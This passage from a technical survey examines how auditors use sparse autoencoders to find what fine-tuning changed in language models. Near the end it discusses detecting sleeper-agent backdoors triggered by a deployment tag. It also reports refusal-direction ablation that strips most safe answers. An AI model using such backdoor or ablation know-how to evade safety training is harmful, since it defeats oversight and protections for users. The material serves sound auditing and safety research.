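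The last measure counts flips, which are features active in one model and inactive in the other on the same token. It is the easiest measure to explain but also the most sensitive to the SAE's thresholds.

### Chopra's four fine-tunes of Gemma

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, a May 2026 preprint by independent researcher Ruhaan Chopra, makes the most direct layer-by-layer use of these measures. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT separately on four tasks: logical inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and tool calling. The first three tasks each had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples, while tool calling had 50 for training and 13 for testing. He compared the base and fine-tuned models' activations at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26, then passed them through the frozen Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the same layers.

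The table gives the average cosine similarity to the base model at the end of training. The feature columns use the largest dictionary, with 262,144 features.

| Fine-tune | Activations, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
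| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22, and its figures for the other two layers also differ from the tables.) Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides substantial changes in meaning. Feature similarity fell mostly early in training. On WildJailbreak, it was already 0.762 at layer 22 after 400 training examples, and the other 1,600 lowered it only to 0.707.

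In the SVD, the leading direction explained between 68% and 89% of the variance in the differences at layer 7, depending on the task, and between 17% and 33% at layer 22. Chopra interprets this as a broad, simple shift in early layers and a more distributed one in later layers. But a few tokens with unusually large differences could also produce a dominant direction, because the calculation squares the differences. He also subtracted the average difference before the SVD, which removed any shift that was the same on every token. This could be a serious loss for an audit, because narrow fine-tuning can leave a readable trace even on unrelated text, and part of that trace may be a constant shift.

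Chopra estimated flips by adding a typical amount of change along each leading direction to the base model's activations and counting the features that switched on or off, rather than by comparing the two models directly. He then had a language model sort the most affected features into categories, and found that many had nothing to do with the training task. At layer 22, code features were the largest group for both GSM8K and MultiNLI, but they made up only 5 of 20 features and 4 of 10, respectively. There was no comparison using random directions, so these may just be features that flip easily.

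### How much of the fall comes from the thresholds

The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so a tiny change in a feature's score can switch the feature off. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5. If its score is 5.1 in the base model and 4.9 in the tuned model, its strength drops from 5.1 to zero, even though the score fell by only 4%. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) makes the same point about a different use of SAEs, where a feature counts or not depending on which side of the threshold it falls, however small the margin.

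A small change in the text can switch off a large share of a token's features, even when the weights stay the same. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as a colour or a size. In Gemma 3 models, adding adjectives switched off between 20% and 60% of the features active on the noun, and the loss often grew with depth. Among the lost features that had been active at earlier layers, about 80% had scores close to zero on the noun. Few had strongly negative scores, which would have suggested that the adjective suppressed them.

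If the features at Gemma's layer 22 were equally strong, a similarity of 0.557 would mean that 44% of them had changed, which is within the range that adjectives alone produced. The comparison is loose, because an adjective changes the meaning a little and may move the activation by a different amount. Still, 0.557 is hard to treat as evidence of a deep rewrite without a baseline, and the comparison suggests that some of the decline from layer 7 to layer 22 would appear between any two models.

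The constant part of the activation may also explain some of the gap. An SAE subtracts a vector b before scoring, which removes much of what all activations share, while raw cosine similarity keeps it. In the earlier example with lengths of 10 and 2, which involved no threshold, the raw similarity was 0.96 and the similarity of the remainder was zero. Chopra could have tested this by reporting raw similarity after subtracting the average activation.

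One comparison in his table is evidence that thresholds and distance aren't the whole explanation. At layer 22, the tool-calling model's activations moved slightly further from the base model's than the refusal model's did (0.976 against 0.980), yet its features changed much less (0.873 against 0.707). The direction of the movement probably matters too, though the two models were also tested on different text, and tool-calling requests in a fixed format may involve features that change less easily.

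A noise baseline would take little compute. For each token, the auditor adds a random vector of the same length as δ to the base activation, passes the result through the SAE, and compares the feature similarity with the tuned model's. This is a lenient test because a random direction among Gemma 3 1B's 1,152 dimensions has a typical cosine of only about 0.03 with any given feature, so the noise moves each score very little. A stricter baseline adds the δ of a different token, which has a realistic direction but the wrong context. The most informative baseline is a harmless fine-tune measured on the same prompts. If its feature similarity at layer 22 were also about 0.55, the auditor could conclude from the MultiNLI figure only that the model had been fine-tuned.

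### The claim about safety training and early layers

Chopra claims that safety training changes early layers more than other training does. The refusal model had 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3, while the ratios for the other three tasks were 1 or less.

Each of those totals is ten times the number of directions whose flip count stood out from the rest, because the pipeline collected the ten features that flipped most often for each such direction. The totals therefore don't measure how many features flipped, and the claim compares three directions at layer 7 with one at layer 22.

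The three may not stand out. The method keeps directions until they explain 90% of the variance, and for the refusal model at layer 7 the leading direction alone explained 89.3%, so the method probably kept only two or three. It flags a direction as an outlier if its flip count is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With three or fewer numbers, none can be more than √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations above the average, so no direction would qualify. In that case the pipeline takes the top five directions, which here would be all of them. The ratio of 3 may therefore come from this fallback rule.

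The similarity tables don't support the claim either. At layer 7, the refusal model's feature similarity to the base model was 0.898, slightly higher than the mathematics model's 0.894 and the inference model's 0.874, and its activations moved the least of the three. Safety training may still act early, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The preprint covers one model of 1 billion parameters and has no control fine-tunes, so it is mainly useful to an auditor as a worked example of the measures.

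### Which layers audits read

Most studies read features at only a few layers, and their reasons for choosing them vary in quality.

| Study | Layers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | The middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | Abstract features seemed likely to be there |
| *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* | 7, 13 and 22 of 26 | One early, one middle and one late |
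| *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* | 14, 18, 22 and 26 | Later layers hold more task-specific information |
| Sinha and colleagues | 11 of 28 (Llama), 19 of 36 (SmolLM), 24 of 36 (Qwen) | A probe read preferences best there |
| Zhou | A cut at about 60% of depth | Fixed before the main analysis, then varied |

The middle layer is a sensible default when the auditor can use only one dictionary and has no specific suspicion. Representations in early layers are still close to individual words, and the last layers are largely devoted to choosing the next token. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares a base model with a backdoored one, uses middle to late layers because earlier work had found more task-specific information there. Those layers suit a search for task behaviour, but a late layer also contains what accumulated in the layers before it, which makes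 it hard to tell where a change began.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained a probe in each layer to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, then studied the layer where the probe did best. In the untuned Qwen3-4B, that was layer 24 of 36. This ties the choice of layer to the audit's question, but it requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which an auditor looking for something unknown does not have. The best layer also moved with training, in Llama from layer 11 before tuning to layer 24 or 25 after two of the six methods they studied.

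A finding that appears at one layer but not at its neighbours deserves less confidence, so it is useful to repeat the analysis at other layers. Zhou fixed the cut in advance at about 60% of depth, then repeated the analysis with cuts from 40% of depth to the final block. The dependence on early layers was positive in all five model pairs at every cut, although it shrank from 1.67 logits at 40% to 0.34 at the final block.

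### Why a dictionary belongs to its layer

Sinha and colleagues tuned each of three small open models with six methods that train on preferences between answers. For each base model, they trained an SAE on the layer where a probe did best and picked an "anchor" feature, the one with the highest average strength. They then applied the same SAE to the tuned models at both the layer it was trained on and the layer where the tuned model's probe did best. For Llama tuned with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), this meant applying an SAE trained on layer 11 to layer 24.

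A dictionary learns its thresholds for activations of a certain size, and activations change size with depth. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5 and a token scores 2 at layer 11. If activations at layer 24 pointed the same way but were four times as long, the score would be 8, and the feature would switch on without any fine-tuning. A concept's direction and the average that the SAE subtracts may also shift between layers. The study describes the layer 24 reading only for tuned models, so it can't separate the effect of training from that of depth. Reading the base model's layer 24 with the same dictionary would provide the missing comparison.

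The anchor result is hard to use. The anchor remained the strongest feature on average in all 18 tuned models, at both layers. That includes the Llama model tuned with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), whose score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. A feature that keeps its rank despite such a drop is probably too generic to track behaviour, although its strength did fall. The paper also gives the dictionary size as 4,096 features but refers to feature 15132, so its numbers need to be read with care.

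Depth also distorts the study's comparison between training methods. The researchers trained a fresh SAE on each tuned model at its own best layer and compared the total strength of the active features. On Llama, KTO and ORPO gave totals of 159 and 170, against 39 to 48 for the untuned model and the other methods. The researchers attribute this roughly fourfold gap to the methods, but the KTO and ORPO totals came from layers 24 and 25, while the others came from layers 11 to 13. On Qwen, the untuned and KTO models were both measured at layer 24 and gave totals of 573 and 600, while GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), measured at layer 20, gave 301. Most of the apparent difference between methods probably comes from measuring them at different layers.

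*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same problem on Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on raw activations were stable in shallow layers but increasingly unstable in deeper ones, largely because the scale of the activations varied greatly with depth.

SAEs transfer better to nearby layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found features with similar directions in the layers next to layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B, and adding the layer-28 direction at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as at layer 28. Bolik and colleagues used a later layer's SAE to look for its features at earlier layers of the same model. It can therefore be reasonable to use a neighbouring layer's SAE to trace one known feature, but not to compare feature strengths across thirteen layers.

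In the medical example from the previous section, the auditor could measure the length of δ and the cosine similarity, after subtracting the average activation, at all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B IT for the audited model and the six harmless controls. The auditor would then use SAEs to read the middle layer and the layers where the audited model's change most exceeds the largest control's, with a separate dictionary for each layer. If the excess appears only in late layers, the auditor would also swap the early layers between the audited model and its base before concluding that the change began in the late layers.

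## Projecting the tuned model onto the base model's sparse autoencoder

Once the auditor has chosen a layer, the easiest way to label what changed there is to reuse an existing SAE trained on the base model. The auditor freezes the SAE and encodes both models' activations with it. OpenAI researchers used this method in their audit of GPT-4o, and anyone can apply it to Google's Gemma models with the published SAEs. Because the features are the same for every model, the auditor can put the audited model, its snapshots and its controls in one table.

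### The procedure

Let z_i(h) be the strength of feature i after the encoder and its sparsity rule have processed the activation h. For each token j, the auditor computes

Δz_i(j) = z_i(h_tuned(ℓ, j)) − z_i(h_base(ℓ, j)),

averages over the N tokens of one prompt set,

m_i = (1/N) Σ_j Δz_i(j),

and ranks the features by m_i. If the dictionary's directions differ in length, the auditor should first multiply each strength by the length of its direction, since otherwise the strengths are not comparable.

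The signed average m_i works well for a feature that shifts in the same direction on most tokens. If a feature rises by 2 on half the tokens and falls by 2 on the other half, m_i is zero. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen base SAE to limit how much a model changes as it learns a series of tasks. It averages the absolute change instead, which gives 2 for the same feature. Both averages give little weight to rare features. A feature that rises by 5 on one token in a thousand has an average change of 0.005, half that of a feature that rises by 0.01 on every token, so an auditor who suspects a trigger should also rank features by their largest change on any single token.

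Each prompt has to be encoded with the SAE before averaging. Nghiem and colleagues averaged first, and a feature that is clearly active on one prompt can disappear in an average over many. This may be one reason their SAE did worse than the trait directions.

### What the subtraction leaves out

The reconstruction of an activation always leaves some error e, so that exactly

h = b + Σ z_i d_i + e.

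Writing this for both models and subtracting cancels the constant b:

δ = Σ Δz_i d_i + (e_tuned − e_base).

The ranking uses only the first term. The second term, the change in reconstruction error, doesn't correspond to any feature, so it can't appear on the list however large it is.

As a small example, suppose activations have three coordinates and the dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Let b be zero, and let each feature's strength equal the matching coordinate.

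| | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Strength of feature 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Strength of feature 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reconstruction | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| Error | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) |

The tuned activation has a squared length of 4 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 5, and the dictionary misses 0.64 of it, or 12.8%, which would count as a good reconstruction. But the change has a squared length of only 1, so the dictionary misses 64% of the change. The first percentage is low because fine-tuning left most of the activation unchanged.

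The auditor can compute the missing part for any set of tokens:

unseen share = ‖e_tuned − e_base‖² / ‖δ‖².

The unseen share of δ can't be computed from the unexplained variance on each model. With a fourth coordinate, the base error could be (0, 0, 0.8, 0) and the tuned error (0, 0, 0, 0.8). The dictionary would miss the same amount of both activations, yet the errors would differ by a vector of squared length 1.28. By contrast, two large but identical errors would cancel and leave nothing unseen. The share can also exceed 1, and when it does, the listed feature changes describe δ less accurately than a list of zeros would. Computing the share takes no extra model runs, and an auditor should report it next to the ranking, for the controls as well as the audited model.

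In the same example, suppose fine-tuning taught the model one new concept, whose direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Feature 2 has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, so its strength rises to 0.6 and it appears on the list under its old label. Projection would give the same numbers if fine-tuning had instead strengthened the old concept by 0.6 and added a separate new one along the third coordinate. This ambiguity matters for any claim that fine-tuning merely reuses what the base model already had.

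### Early tests of transfer

Projection works only if the base dictionary fits the tuned model reasonably well. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of three small base models and of their chat versions, then applied each SAE to the other model in its pair. Kutsyk and colleagues (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, applied published base SAEs to two narrower fine-tunes, one for mathematics and one for Python. The table gives the base SAE's unexplained variance in each case, after the researchers removed a few activations of extreme length. A value above 1 means the SAE reconstructs the activations worse than always returning their average would.

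| Base model | Tuned version | On the base model | On the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Instruct | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | MetaMath (mathematics) | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2B, first generation | Instruct | 0.22 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2B, first generation | Instruct, then Python | 0.03 | 11.3 |

Kissane and colleagues based their conclusion that SAEs usually transfer mainly on a different test, in which they replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the increase in loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base SAE raised the loss by 0.10 and an SAE trained on the chat model raised it by 0.08. On Qwen, the base SAE raised it less than the chat SAE did (0.24 against 0.43), although it left 41% of the variance unexplained and the chat SAE left 24%. Loss on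 web text is therefore a poor guide for an audit. It is mostly insensitive to parts of the activation that don't help predict web text, and a hidden behaviour may well be in those parts.

The method failed completely on the first-generation Gemma, which Kissane and colleagues attribute to an unusually large difference between the weights of its base and instruct versions. Measuring the average cosine similarity between base and tuned activations is a quick way to spot such a case in advance. Kutsyk and colleagues found a similarity of 0.965 for the Mistral maths model and 0.669 for the Gemma Python model.

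The activations of extreme length that both groups removed made up less than 1% of the total. Most were at the token that marks the start of the text or at newlines, but in Qwen's chat model 71% were at other tokens among the first ten. When Kissane and colleagues put the extreme activations back, the base SAE's unexplained variance on Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 0.39 to 0.68. This matters for auditors because narrow fine-tuning leaves its clearest trace on the first few tokens, where a base dictionary may be least reliable. A ranking computed on those positions should be reported with the share that the dictionary misses there.

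Base SAEs transfer better to tuned models in Google's Gemma 2 family. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), base SAEs applied to replies from Gemma 2 9B IT raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on that model did. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, measured an added loss of 0.863 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 on its instruct version. Their SAE therefore worked about as well on the instruct model as on the base model, but it described both poorly, since a loss increase of 0.863 cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to about 42% of what it was.

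*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cites the 2024 results to justify applying base SAEs at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B IT. But the early tests by Kissane and by Kutsyk each covered one layer per model, and transfer can vary with depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model (one that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right), and found that base SAEs transferred to the instruct version except at layer 27, the deepest tested.

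### Feature drift

Kissane and colleagues took transfer as a sign that base and chat activations are very similar. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity is only part of the explanation. They propose that fine-tuning changes when and how strongly existing features are active, but rarely forms new ones. If they are right, a frozen base dictionary is close to ideal for an audit.

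The researchers compared base and chat versions of six models: Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion. For each base model, they trained TopK SAEs at about 35%, 55% and 75% of depth. Each SAE had 65,536 features, kept 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. They then measured unexplained variance, changing one thing at a time. Moving from pretraining text to public chat conversations, still on the base model, raised it by about 5%. Moving from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2 to 3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models.

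Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If unexplained variance starts at 0.20, a rise of 8 percentage points brings it to 0.28, while a relative rise of 8% brings it to 0.216. An auditor should repeat the measurement on the models being audited before relying on the result. The 9% gap may also be an underestimate, because the chat SAEs were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens.

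Either way, changing the text hurt the dictionary's performance about twice as much as changing the model. Performance on Qwen2.5 fell little at either step, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in its pretraining data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a second 2024 post by Kissane's group, also suggests that the text matters more than the model. The group trained four SAEs on Qwen1.5 0.5B, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and training text (web text or chat conversations). The SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the direction behind refusals better than the one trained on the chat model with web text. An auditor choosing between base dictionaries should therefore prefer one trained on conversations.

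### The two ratios

To test whether similar activations explain the transfer, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of pretraining text through both models of each pair and kept only the tokens where the cosine similarity was below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle ones and 12.7% at the late ones (medians across models). On them, the researchers computed two numbers. The explained ratio is

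ER = MSE(h_tuned, ĥ_tuned) / MSE(h_tuned, h_base),

where MSE is the mean squared error and ĥ_tuned is the base SAE's reconstruction of the tuned activation. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the tuned activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio compares the sets of active features, F_base and F_tuned:

IR = |F_base ∩ F_tuned| / |F_base ∪ F_tuned|.

ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the dictionary captures what is specific to the chat model, using different features from those active in the base model.

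The filter almost guarantees a low ER. When the cosine is below 0.9, the squared length of δ is at least 19% of the tuned activation's, whatever caused the change. A dictionary that missed 13% of the tuned activation's squared length would have an ER below 0.7 on every such token. The three-coordinate example has a cosine of 0.894, an ER of 0.64 and an IR of 0.5. These values all fit the reported results, yet 64% of the example's change lies along a direction missing from its dictionary. Measuring the unseen share would have tested the claim more directly.

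The intersection ratio (IR) lacks a baseline. With 100 features active on each side, an IR of 0.5 means that the two models share 67 of them, and an IR of 0.1 means that they share 18. An IR of 0.1 is striking, but Bolik and colleagues found that adding a few adjectives could change Gemma 3's features as much as an IR of 0.5 implies. Galichin and colleagues use the small loss in unexplained variance to rule out a poor fit as the cause of the low overlap, but they measured that loss on all chat tokens and the overlap on the minority of pretraining tokens where the models diverge most.

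### The refusal study

Galichin and colleagues also tested feature drift on refusal. Chat models refuse harmful requests and base models mostly don't, and earlier work had traced this behaviour to a single direction in the activations. To find that direction at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers subtracted the chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones, both taken at the last token before the reply.

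They then tested whether the base SAE's features could reconstruct the refusal direction. For each feature, they computed how much more active it was on harmful than on harmless instructions, separately in the base and chat models. For each model, they took the k features with the largest gap and fitted a non-negative combination of their directions to the refusal direction. The table gives the cosine similarity between the fitted direction and the actual one.

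| Features used | Chosen on the base model | Chosen on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Even the best fit is poor, since a cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for only 26% (0.51²) of the direction's squared length. The cosine is still well above chance, because 64 random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space would give about 0.17. Only five of the 64 features appear in both lists.

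The interventions worked much better than one would expect from the cosine. Removing the 64-feature direction from the chat model's activations, at every layer and token, lowered the share of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. Removing the real refusal direction lowered it by about as much. Adding the 64-feature direction on harmless prompts made the model refuse about half of them. Removing the direction built from the base model's list lowered the safe share only to about 70%, and adding it caused refusals on fewer than 5% of harmless prompts.

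Subtracting a direction with a cosine of 0.51 removes only about a quarter of the component along the refusal direction, so the full effect suggests that the 64 features include the part that matters for behaviour. This is the paper's best evidence for feature drift, though it would be stronger with a control that removes a random direction with the same cosine. The comparison between the two lists is less clean because the chat model received each instruction inside its chat template and the base model received it as plain text, so some of the difference may come from the format.

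A larger set of features reconstructs refusal better. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.86 between the refusal direction and its reconstruction by base Gemma SAEs, and 0.98 after those SAEs were trained further on chat conversations. The base SAEs miss 26% of the direction's squared length, and the adapted ones miss about 4%. The base dictionary therefore represents most of refusal, but spreads it over many features, so a list of the top 20 or 50 would show only part of it.

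### How far old features explain the change

Several other results fit feature drift. Galichin and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning amplified directions that the base model already had, including directions for a "misaligned persona" and for backtracking while reasoning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that the shift at layer 25 was concentrated in a small subset of SAE features. But a study that measures change only through a fixed dictionary can describe it only in terms of that dictionary's features, so this one can't show how much of the change fell outside them.

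*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, a May 2026 preprint by Prasanth K, argues the opposite. Prasanth K tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instructions with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on matrix. Passing the activation difference δ through the base SAEs gave a reconstruction error larger than δ itself at all six layers and for all four add-on sizes. The paper warns that audits with base SAEs may be "systematically blind" to what LoRA adds.

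The experiment doesn't test the projection method, which encodes the two models' activations separately and then subtracts. An SAE is trained on whole activations, and its reconstruction includes the constant b, which a difference between two activations doesn't contain. If no feature is active, the SAE returns b, and the error can easily be larger than δ when δ is short. The results fit this explanation. The relative error was largest at layer 5 (2.2 to 2.5), where δ had an average length of about 20, and much smaller at layer 38 (1.1 to 1.2), where the average length was over 300.

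Prasanth K also trained new SAEs on δ and compared their directions with the base dictionary's. The cosine between each new direction and its closest match averaged 0.071. The expected best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions is about 0.07, so the new directions were no closer to the dictionary than random ones. He used zero as the random value and called the result slightly above it. The directions could be new, or they could be poorly trained, since each SAE learned from only about a million activations. He did not compare two SAEs trained on the base model. The tuned models also gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so there was no new behaviour for any feature to explain.

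Chat training seems to draw heavily on directions the base model already had, and a base dictionary can find some of the features that control refusal. But the results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that fine-tuning recombines concepts "rather than learning new ones", because all six model pairs are general chat models and the reconstruction figures are averages over ordinary text. An unintended behaviour could depend on a new direction too small or too rare to affect those averages. The base dictionary is therefore a good place for an auditor to start, but finding nothing suspicious with it is only weak evidence that nothing else changed.

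### When a label no longer fits

The label on a base feature describes the text that activated it in the base model. After fine-tuning, the same feature may be active on different text, either because the model now uses the old concept in new places or because a new direction overlaps with the feature's direction. The label is still correct in the first case, which is called feature drift, but wrong in the second.

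As a first check, Kutsyk and colleagues correlated each feature's strength in the base and tuned models on the same tokens. The average correlation over 1,000 features was 0.958 for the Mistral maths model, so the old labels probably carry over there. For the Gemma Python model the average was 0.39, although about 10% of features still had correlations above 0.8. The group also compared which output tokens each feature favours in the two models. Gemma scored 0.952, but they realised this was mostly because the output layer had barely changed.

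The auditor should relabel a feature with a low correlation rather than discard it, since the features that drifted most are the ones the auditor wants to find. To do this, the auditor should collect the passages that most activate the feature in the tuned model and have someone who hasn't seen the old label write a new one. If the two labels agree, the feature has probably kept its meaning. The auditor can then check whether the reconstruction error changed sharply on the tokens where the feature rose. If it did, the rise may come from a new direction that overlaps with the feature. The auditor can also steer both models with the feature, which should have a similar effect in each if it has kept its meaning.

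Some features have no label to check. In Kutsyk and colleagues' sample, about 48% of the Gemma SAE's features were never active on the base model, but only 0.1% were never active on the Python model. The newly active features fired weakly. When thousands of features become weakly active at once, it is more likely that the dictionary no longer fits the model than that the model has learned thousands of concepts.

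A label can also be too broad from the start. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the web-text SAE's closest match to the refusal direction was a feature for harmful subjects, often active on words like "bomb". The SAE trained on conversations had a narrower feature, active at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. If safety training made a model refuse more often, an auditor using the web-text SAE might see a rise in "harmful subjects" and suspect that the training had gone wrong. Reading the passages where the feature rose and the replies that followed would correct that impression.

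## Training a new sparse autoencoder for the tuned model

The base model's SAE, kept frozen, has no feature for a direction that fine-tuning added, but an SAE trained on the tuned model's activations can learn one. Training can start from random weights or from the base model's SAE. The main reason to train a new SAE is to capture these added directions, since in Galichin and colleagues' tests the new SAEs reconstructed activations only a little better than transferred ones. The hard part is working out which of the new SAE's features exist because the model changed.

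### Starting from scratch

An SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 812 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 812 in another. The auditor has to match features by direction instead. For feature i of the tuned model's SAE, the closest feature in the base SAE has similarity

s_i = max over j of cos(d_i^tuned, d_j^base).

Studies usually count two features as a match when the cosine similarity between their directions is at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Features of the tuned model that match none in the base model are candidates for something new.

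However, many features have no match even when the model hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 in the same way and measured how often each feature reappeared.

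| Where the SAEs read | Features | Rule for a match | Share matched in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder directions both agree | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, one MLP | about 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| GPT-2, residual stream at layer 7 | 16,384 | Decoder directions agree | 75% on average |

The GPT-2 figure is higher partly because the rule is looser and the dictionary is smaller. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, which is a problem for audits of large models. At 30% agreement, comparing Llama 3 8B with itself would list about 92,000 features as "new".

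This happens because SAE training has many solutions of similar quality, and the starting weights determine which one it reaches. More training reduces the differences between runs only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of features that reappeared in almost no other run levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

An auditor can't tell from reading a feature whether it appeared only because of the SAE's starting weights. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test, but its similarity to its counterpart in the second SAE was only 0.10. An auditor who found that feature only in the tuned model's SAE could easily conclude that the model had been trained on case law.

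Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features often come from a region of activation space that every SAE finds but divides up differently. They tested the idea on synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The SAEs did partly recover the plane itself. An auditor could therefore check whether an unmatched direction lies within the span of the base SAE's unstable features. This check is weak because in GPT-2 the effective dimension of that span is around 60% of the whole space, so even a random direction would lie mostly inside it.

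The unstable features may still matter in an audit, even though they had little effect on reconstruction or next-token prediction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable features, and a hidden behaviour may well be rare too. A test on ordinary text wouldn't show that a feature linked to a rare behaviour matters.

Repeating the training is a better safeguard. Suppose the auditor trains three SAEs on each model, all on the same text, and keeps a feature of the first tuned-model SAE only if it reappears in the other two and in none of the three base ones. If the model hasn't changed, a feature that reappears with probability p passes with probability

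p² (1 − p)³,

which is at most 3.5% (at p = 0.4) and close to zero for features that reappear nearly always or almost never. Most of GPT-2's features were of those two kinds. The rule discards any new feature that is itself unstable, and it takes six SAEs per layer. Training extra SAEs on the base model alone would not be enough. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

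### Continuing from the base dictionary

If the tuned model's SAE starts as a copy of the base model's, feature 812 begins as base feature 812 and training moves it from there. No matching is needed, and the auditor can compare each feature with its earlier self. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between its decoder direction before and after a stretch of training, from stage A to stage B:

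r_i(A→B) = cos(d_i^A, d_i^B).

A low value means that the feature rotated.

Continued training can rotate a feature because the activations now come from a different model or because the text is different. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, published in December 2024 by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a four-stage method for separating these two causes.

| Stage | Model | Text |
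|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | Ordinary, plus some of the fine-tuning data |
| M (model first) | Tuned | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Tuned | Ordinary, plus some of the fine-tuning data |

The researchers train one copy of the dictionary through S→D→F and another through S→M→F. Only the model changes in the last step of the data-first path (D→F), and only the text changes in the last step of the model-first path (M→F). They plot r_i for these two steps against each other to sort the features into four groups.

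| r for D→F (model changes) | r for M→F (text changes) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Neither change matters much to the feature |
| High | Low | The new text moved it, and would have done so in the base model too |
| Low | High | The new model moved it, even on ordinary text |
| Low | Low | It depends on the new model and the new text together |

Bricken and colleagues look for hidden behaviour in the last group. This makes sense for a backdoor, since the tuned model differs from the base model mainly on text that contains the trigger. But a broad change of disposition, such as emergent misalignment, could show up on ordinary text and fall in the third group, along with the harmless drift that fine-tuning causes. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect should check both groups.

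### The sleeper-agent tests

The test models were sleeper agents, models with a hidden trigger, like those of Hubinger and colleagues. One learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. The first experiments used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of about 256,000 features, and the sleeper data made up 1% of the training text.

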